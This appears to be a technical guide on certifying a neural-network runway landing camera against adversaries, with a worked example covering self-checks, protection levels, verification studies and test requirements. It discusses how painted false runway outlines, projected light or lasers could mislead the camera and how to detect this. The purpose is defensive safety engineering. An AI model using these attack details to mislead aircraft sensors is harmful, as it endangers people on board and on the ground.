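The certifier can begin by supposing that the attacker controls the model's output completely. If the rest of the system would still prevent the accident, the model needs no defence of its own against that attack. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether anyone can describe the attacker's options mathematically:

| Situation | What to demand |
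|---|---|
| The security assessment finds no realistic attacker who can reach the model's input | Neither |
| An attacker can reach the input, but other safeguards prevent harm whatever the model does | Neither for the model, but an adaptive test of the safeguards |
| The attacker's possible changes fit into a set that a verifier can handle, and a failure could cause serious injury or death | A certificate for the exact weights, covering the whole set, and an adaptive test of anything outside the proof |
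| The changes fit into such a set, but a failure would do little harm | An adaptive test |
| The changes involve stickers, light or objects that nobody can describe completely | An adaptive test with real or simulated objects |

A certificate that covers a smaller set of inputs than the attacker can produce does not meet the requirement, however high the certified accuracy. If the verifier leaves too many images undecided, or the attack in the adaptive test succeeds with resources the attacker could plausibly have, the manufacturer has to change the system or accept a narrower approval.

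Where a failure could kill many people, the manufacturer should add a safeguard that an attack on the model cannot also defeat, or leave the decision to something other than the model. Passing an adaptive test is not enough, because many defences have passed their inventors' tests and then failed against someone else's.

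## A worked example: a runway landing camera certified under both assumptions

EASA's concept paper includes a use case on a landing camera, Daedalean's Visual Landing System. The use case draws on EASA's 2020 report with the company and a 2022 FAA report. The system works well for comparing the two assumptions because it is fairly simple, and because people near an airport can alter part of the camera's view without touching the aircraft.

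The specification follows EASA's description, with some additions. The named airports and alert limits are illustrative, and the failure target is the figure for hazardous failures in large aeroplanes, applied here to a small aircraft.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Function | Show the pilot how far the aircraft is from the planned glide path, sideways and vertically |
| Conditions | Daylight, good visibility, hard-surface runways at named airports |
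| Input | Colour images of 512 × 512 pixels from one camera on the nose |
| Other sources | GPS and terrain heights, plus the radio landing system (ILS) for comparison where the airport has one |
| Output | Position relative to the runway, its uncertainty, and a flag for invalid results |
| Alert limits | 10 m sideways and 15 m vertically, at 2 km from the runway |
| Failure target | Misleading guidance without a warning at most once in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) |

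EASA considers failures as severe as "hazardous" possible when the camera only advises the pilot, and would consider more severe ones possible if the camera fed an autopilot. The use case's entry on information security covers checksums for stored images and the integrity of training in the cloud, but does not mention anyone changing the scene in front of the camera.

Valentin's thesis adds the useful condition that each image must have one clear right answer. His example of an image that fails this condition shows two adjacent runways. Someone could create such an image on purpose by painting or projecting a second runway.

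A manufacturer cannot simply copy its operating limits from published projects. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents new data sets for landing systems, these projects rarely describe their data or operational design domain in detail.

### How the camera can check itself

Three years after his thesis, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, described a landing camera that can reject some of its own errors. They adapted a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals:

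1. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, giving more weight to the more certain ones.
3. The program calculates where the real corners should appear from that position and compares them with the network's answers.
4. It divides each difference by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting in step 2. If the total T is too high, it rejects the image.

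Four corners have eight coordinates, while position and orientation take six numbers, which leaves two to spare for the check. If the errors are Gaussian and the standard deviations are right, then

P(T > t) = e^(−t/2).

A manufacturer that accepts one false alarm in 100,000 images would therefore set the threshold t at about 23. (The published pseudocode has the final comparison the wrong way round and would reject the good images. The surrounding text describes the rule correctly.)

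The team used 10,093 runway images for training and 1,261 for validation. The best of three networks placed the corners with an average error of 0.50 pixels. In one image, a network put the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fits such a runway, so the check flagged the image. When the team simulated the same error across the validation images, the check's totals were clearly separate from those without the error. A certifier should ask for these results on runways absent from the training data, since a random split can put pictures of the same runway in both sets.

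Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect a fault if the errors in all corners are perfectly correlated. A complete false outline painted 12 m to one side of the real runway could have this effect. If the network followed it, all four estimated corners would be consistent with the same wrong position.

### How large an undetected error can be

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculated how wrong the position could be when the check finds nothing. Their protection level is a bound on the error that holds with a stated probability even if there is an undetected fault:

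PL = g · λ + k · σ.

In the first term, λ is the size of the disagreement between corners at which a fault has a small, fixed chance of passing the check, and g is how far the worst such fault moves the position per unit of disagreement. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position and k is a multiplier that depends on the accepted risk. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system marks itself unavailable.

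In a simulation with corner errors of one pixel, the protection levels at 2 km were between 24 and 52 m for sideways position and height, so the example camera would be unavailable at that distance. When other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation, which was treated as exactly known, the bounds fell to about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height, but the bound on distance along the approach was still almost 140 m. On a 3° glide path, a distance error that large changes the planned height by about 7 m, so the vertical guidance could be off by 13 m, just within the limit. Using more points on the runway also helped, reducing the bound on distance at 1 km from over 400 m with four points to below 26 m with 30.

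The bounds also depend on how often corners fail together. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently in one image in 10,000, and leave measuring the real rate to future work. Two corners would then fail together in about six images in 100 million. But glare at the far end of the runway would affect both far corners. If one fault in ten also affected a second corner, two corners would fail together in about four images in 100,000, which is four times the paper's risk budget. With four corners and unknown orientation, the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time, so its bound would not cover an error in both far corners, even though the check caught the 184 m error.

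With no restriction on which corners can be wrong, the protection level is infinite. So if an attacker can alter the whole outline of the runway, the system needs a source of information other than the image.

### Verification and search on runway networks

Mathematical proofs so far cover only parts of such a system. *VerifIoU* (2024) examined a small experimental network that draws a box around the runway. In one frame, a brightness change of 0.002 (about half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced the guaranteed overlap with the correct box to 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match. The real overlap may be higher, because the proof gives only a lower bound.

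Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended verification to camera movements in three dimensions. Their method assumes a mostly flat scene, which suits a runway. They used it to find weaknesses to camera motion in a network that only reports whether a runway is visible. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), a study of an Airbus prototype, covered three common image changes and left simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast to future work. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, went further and verified a landing controller together with the aircraft's motion. They did this by adding a mathematical model of the camera to the network.

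A search can test the whole chain from image to position, but it cannot prove that the chain is robust. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, varied camera roll and contrast on 100 runway images and looked for position errors above 1,000 m. The standard gradient-based attack often did worse than random trials. A method that repeatedly divides the range of settings and concentrates on the most promising parts found such errors and narrowed the search by more than 80% within ten rounds. If a manufacturer reports only that a gradient attack found no large errors, that is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

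The 1,000 m limit is much too loose for the example camera. On 1,000 images without added disturbances, the median error was 201 m. It was still about 70 m when the solver received the correct corners.

A wrong estimate also matters only if it affects the aircraft's path. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates the probability that an aircraft steered by TaxiNet eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far. A related study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), counts any deviation beyond 8 m or 35° as a failure. These probabilities are more useful to a certifier than average pixel errors, but they hold only if the network errs as often in service as in the model.

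The camera's position can matter too. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, an off-centre camera had a wider view of the runway from the left of the centreline than from the right. Errors were especially large when the aircraft started on the right with a negative heading, and in one such run it ended up off the runway. A manufacturer should report results for each side separately.

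### Attacks with objects on the ground

There is little public evidence on whether objects near a runway can mislead a landing camera. Fremont and colleagues added a tyre mark to the runway in early TaxiNet simulations but removed it because its effect was negligible, though nobody had designed the mark to cause an error. Julian and colleagues cropped out the sky and fixed the image's average brightness, partly to make their taxi network more robust. Computed changes still defeated the network, but they covered the whole image, and no one on the ground could make such changes.

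Studies of printed patches in other settings reached different conclusions. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an attack meant to let someone who knows the network's weights fully control a camera-guided drone. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested printed patches in a desert against detectors for aerial images and found the patches "entirely ineffective". Neither study tested a landing camera, so a certifier needs a test on the product itself.

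A flat pattern on the ground is difficult to use because the camera views it at a shallow angle. An aircraft on a 3° glide path is about 52 m high at 1 km from the runway. From there, a sheet 10 m square would be about 74 pixels wide but only four pixels high in the image from the camera in Bruvik and colleagues' simulation. An attacker would need a very long pattern, an upright board or a light. Airport staff are more likely to notice a long pattern or a board, but a light can stand outside the fence.

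### Two sets of requirements

The assumed attacker can paint or place objects near the runway and shine light at the camera, but cannot touch the aircraft. If the certifier assumes this attacker, both sets apply. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Subject | Attacker | Evidence | Pass criterion | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway surface | None | 300,000 simulated approaches, with rubber marks, repairs and worn paint as common as at the named airports | No error beyond the alert limits without a warning | The simulator may lack a mark that exists at an airport |
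| Runway surface | On the ground | Testers who have the weights design markings and objects, in simulation and then on a closed runway | No error beyond the limits without a warning after 60 working days | Someone may find a better attack |
| Light | None | Recordings with low sun and wet tarmac, and a search for the worst mix of camera angle and contrast | No error beyond the limits without a warning | The search covers only the factors it varies |
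| Light | On the ground | Lamps, lasers and projectors at public places with a view of the approach | A warning within one second of any error beyond the limits | An attacker can still make the guidance unavailable |
| Corner check | None | Totals T on runways absent from training | At most one false alarm in 1,000 approaches | The check misses errors that all corners share |
| Corner check | On the ground | Complete false outlines, painted or projected | No credit for this check, so the GPS comparison has to give the warning | The image alone cannot reveal a consistent false runway |
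| Comparison with GPS | None | 300 simulated camera errors beyond the limits | A warning every time | A wrong runway position in the database affects both sources |
| Comparison with GPS | On the ground | 300 false outlines in different positions | A warning every time | The comparison fails if GPS is missing or forged |
| Service | None | Weather, light and camera–GPS differences from every landing | Conditions stay within the shares assumed at approval | Very rare failures do not show up |
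| Service | On the ground | Daily inspection of the runway and its surroundings | Named airport staff confirm each inspection | A faint pattern may look harmless |

In the set without an attacker, 300,000 approaches with no failures put the rate of misleading guidance below about 10⁻⁵ per approach, and 300 simulated errors with no misses put the GPS comparison's miss rate below about 1%, both by the 3/n rule. If the camera and the comparison fail independently, multiplying the two bounds gives about 10⁻⁷ per approach, which meets the target at one approach per flight hour. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. This calculation does not apply to the attacker, who can repeat whichever approach works.

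Neither set asks for a norm-ball certificate, because neither assumes anyone who can change pixel values directly.

Comparing the camera with GPS is a problem because the camera is most useful when GPS is unavailable. If an attacker is assumed, the certificate should allow the guidance only when GPS, ILS or another independent source confirms it. Ghazanfari and colleagues list geometric comparison with a lidar among the defences for camera systems in general. This would work without satellites but needs another sensor. Forged GPS signals are outside this threat model, so the security file has to record who deals with them.

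The comparison should use the camera's position estimate before the aircraft's navigation software combines it with other data. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes feeding the visual position, as an independent source, into a Kalman filter, which merges measurements over time. If a false position enters the filter before the comparison, it can pull the combined estimate towards itself and make the difference look smaller.

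### Writing the assumption into the certificate

A certificate based only on the first set should state the missing attacker as an assumption that someone can later check:

| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Nobody will alter the ground or aim light at the camera to mislead it at the 12 named airports |
| Justified by | The manufacturer's head of security, by name and date, with a signed statement from each airport |
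| Evidence | Patrol records, a survey of public places with a view of the approach, and a feasibility rating of 40 points |
| Review | Every year, and after any event that ends the assumption |

The 40 points come from the example scoring method for road vehicles, used here only for illustration. They consist of 17 for six months of development, six for an expert, seven for confidential knowledge and ten for difficult access. If the model leaked and development took only a month, the total would fall to 20, or "low" feasibility. If someone then published a pattern that a proficient person could copy in a week, the total would fall to 14, or "medium". A new public road beside the runway could reduce it to five, or "high". The camera itself would not have changed and would still pass every test in the first set.

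The certificate should therefore say which events end the assumption and what happens next:

| Event | Who reports it | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes an attack on a runway network that uses objects or light | The manufacturer, which monitors new research | Switches the guidance off within 24 hours, until tests show that the attack fails on this product |
| The weights leak, or a unit goes missing | The manufacturer or the operator | Switches the guidance off until the system has met the second set of requirements |
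| A road opens near the runway, or patrols stop | The airport | Stops using the guidance at that airport until a new assessment is complete |
| The manufacturer offers a connection to the autopilot | The manufacturer | Does not install it until the certifier has approved the new function |

Switching the guidance off causes little disruption here because the pilot can see the runway and land without it. An aircraft that depended on the camera would need a backup landing method in place before its first flight. Otherwise, the operator would be under pressure to keep using the guidance after the assumption had failed.

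### A reflection that neither team tests

A contractor working beside the runway covers equipment with reflective sheets. For 20 minutes on clear mornings, the sheets reflect the sun into the cameras of approaching aircraft, and the glare hides the far corners of the runway.

The safety team once listed "strong light aimed at the camera" but passed it to the security team because it sounded like a laser attack. The security team removed it because light is not an electronic interaction. The safety tests cover the sun and its reflection on wet tarmac, so both files look complete.

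The teams' shared list should describe what reaches the camera, here strong light from below the horizon, so that the safety team still handles reflective sheets even if the security team handles lasers.

### A test that passes after the assumption has lapsed

Two years after approval, the manufacturer replaces its own network design with a publicly available one and trains it further on public runway images. The average corner error falls from 0.80 to 0.50 pixels, the difference that Valentin and colleagues measured between two public networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet B5. The update passes every test in the first set.

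The feasibility rating still gives seven points for confidential knowledge, although anyone can now train a close substitute for the model. The test images cannot reveal this problem because they show ordinary runways, which the new network handles better than the old one did.

Before each release, a named person should confirm in writing that every assumption in the certificate still holds, and the certifier should treat a missing confirmation as a failed test. For this update, asking whether an outsider could now build a similar model would have been enough to reopen the security assessment.
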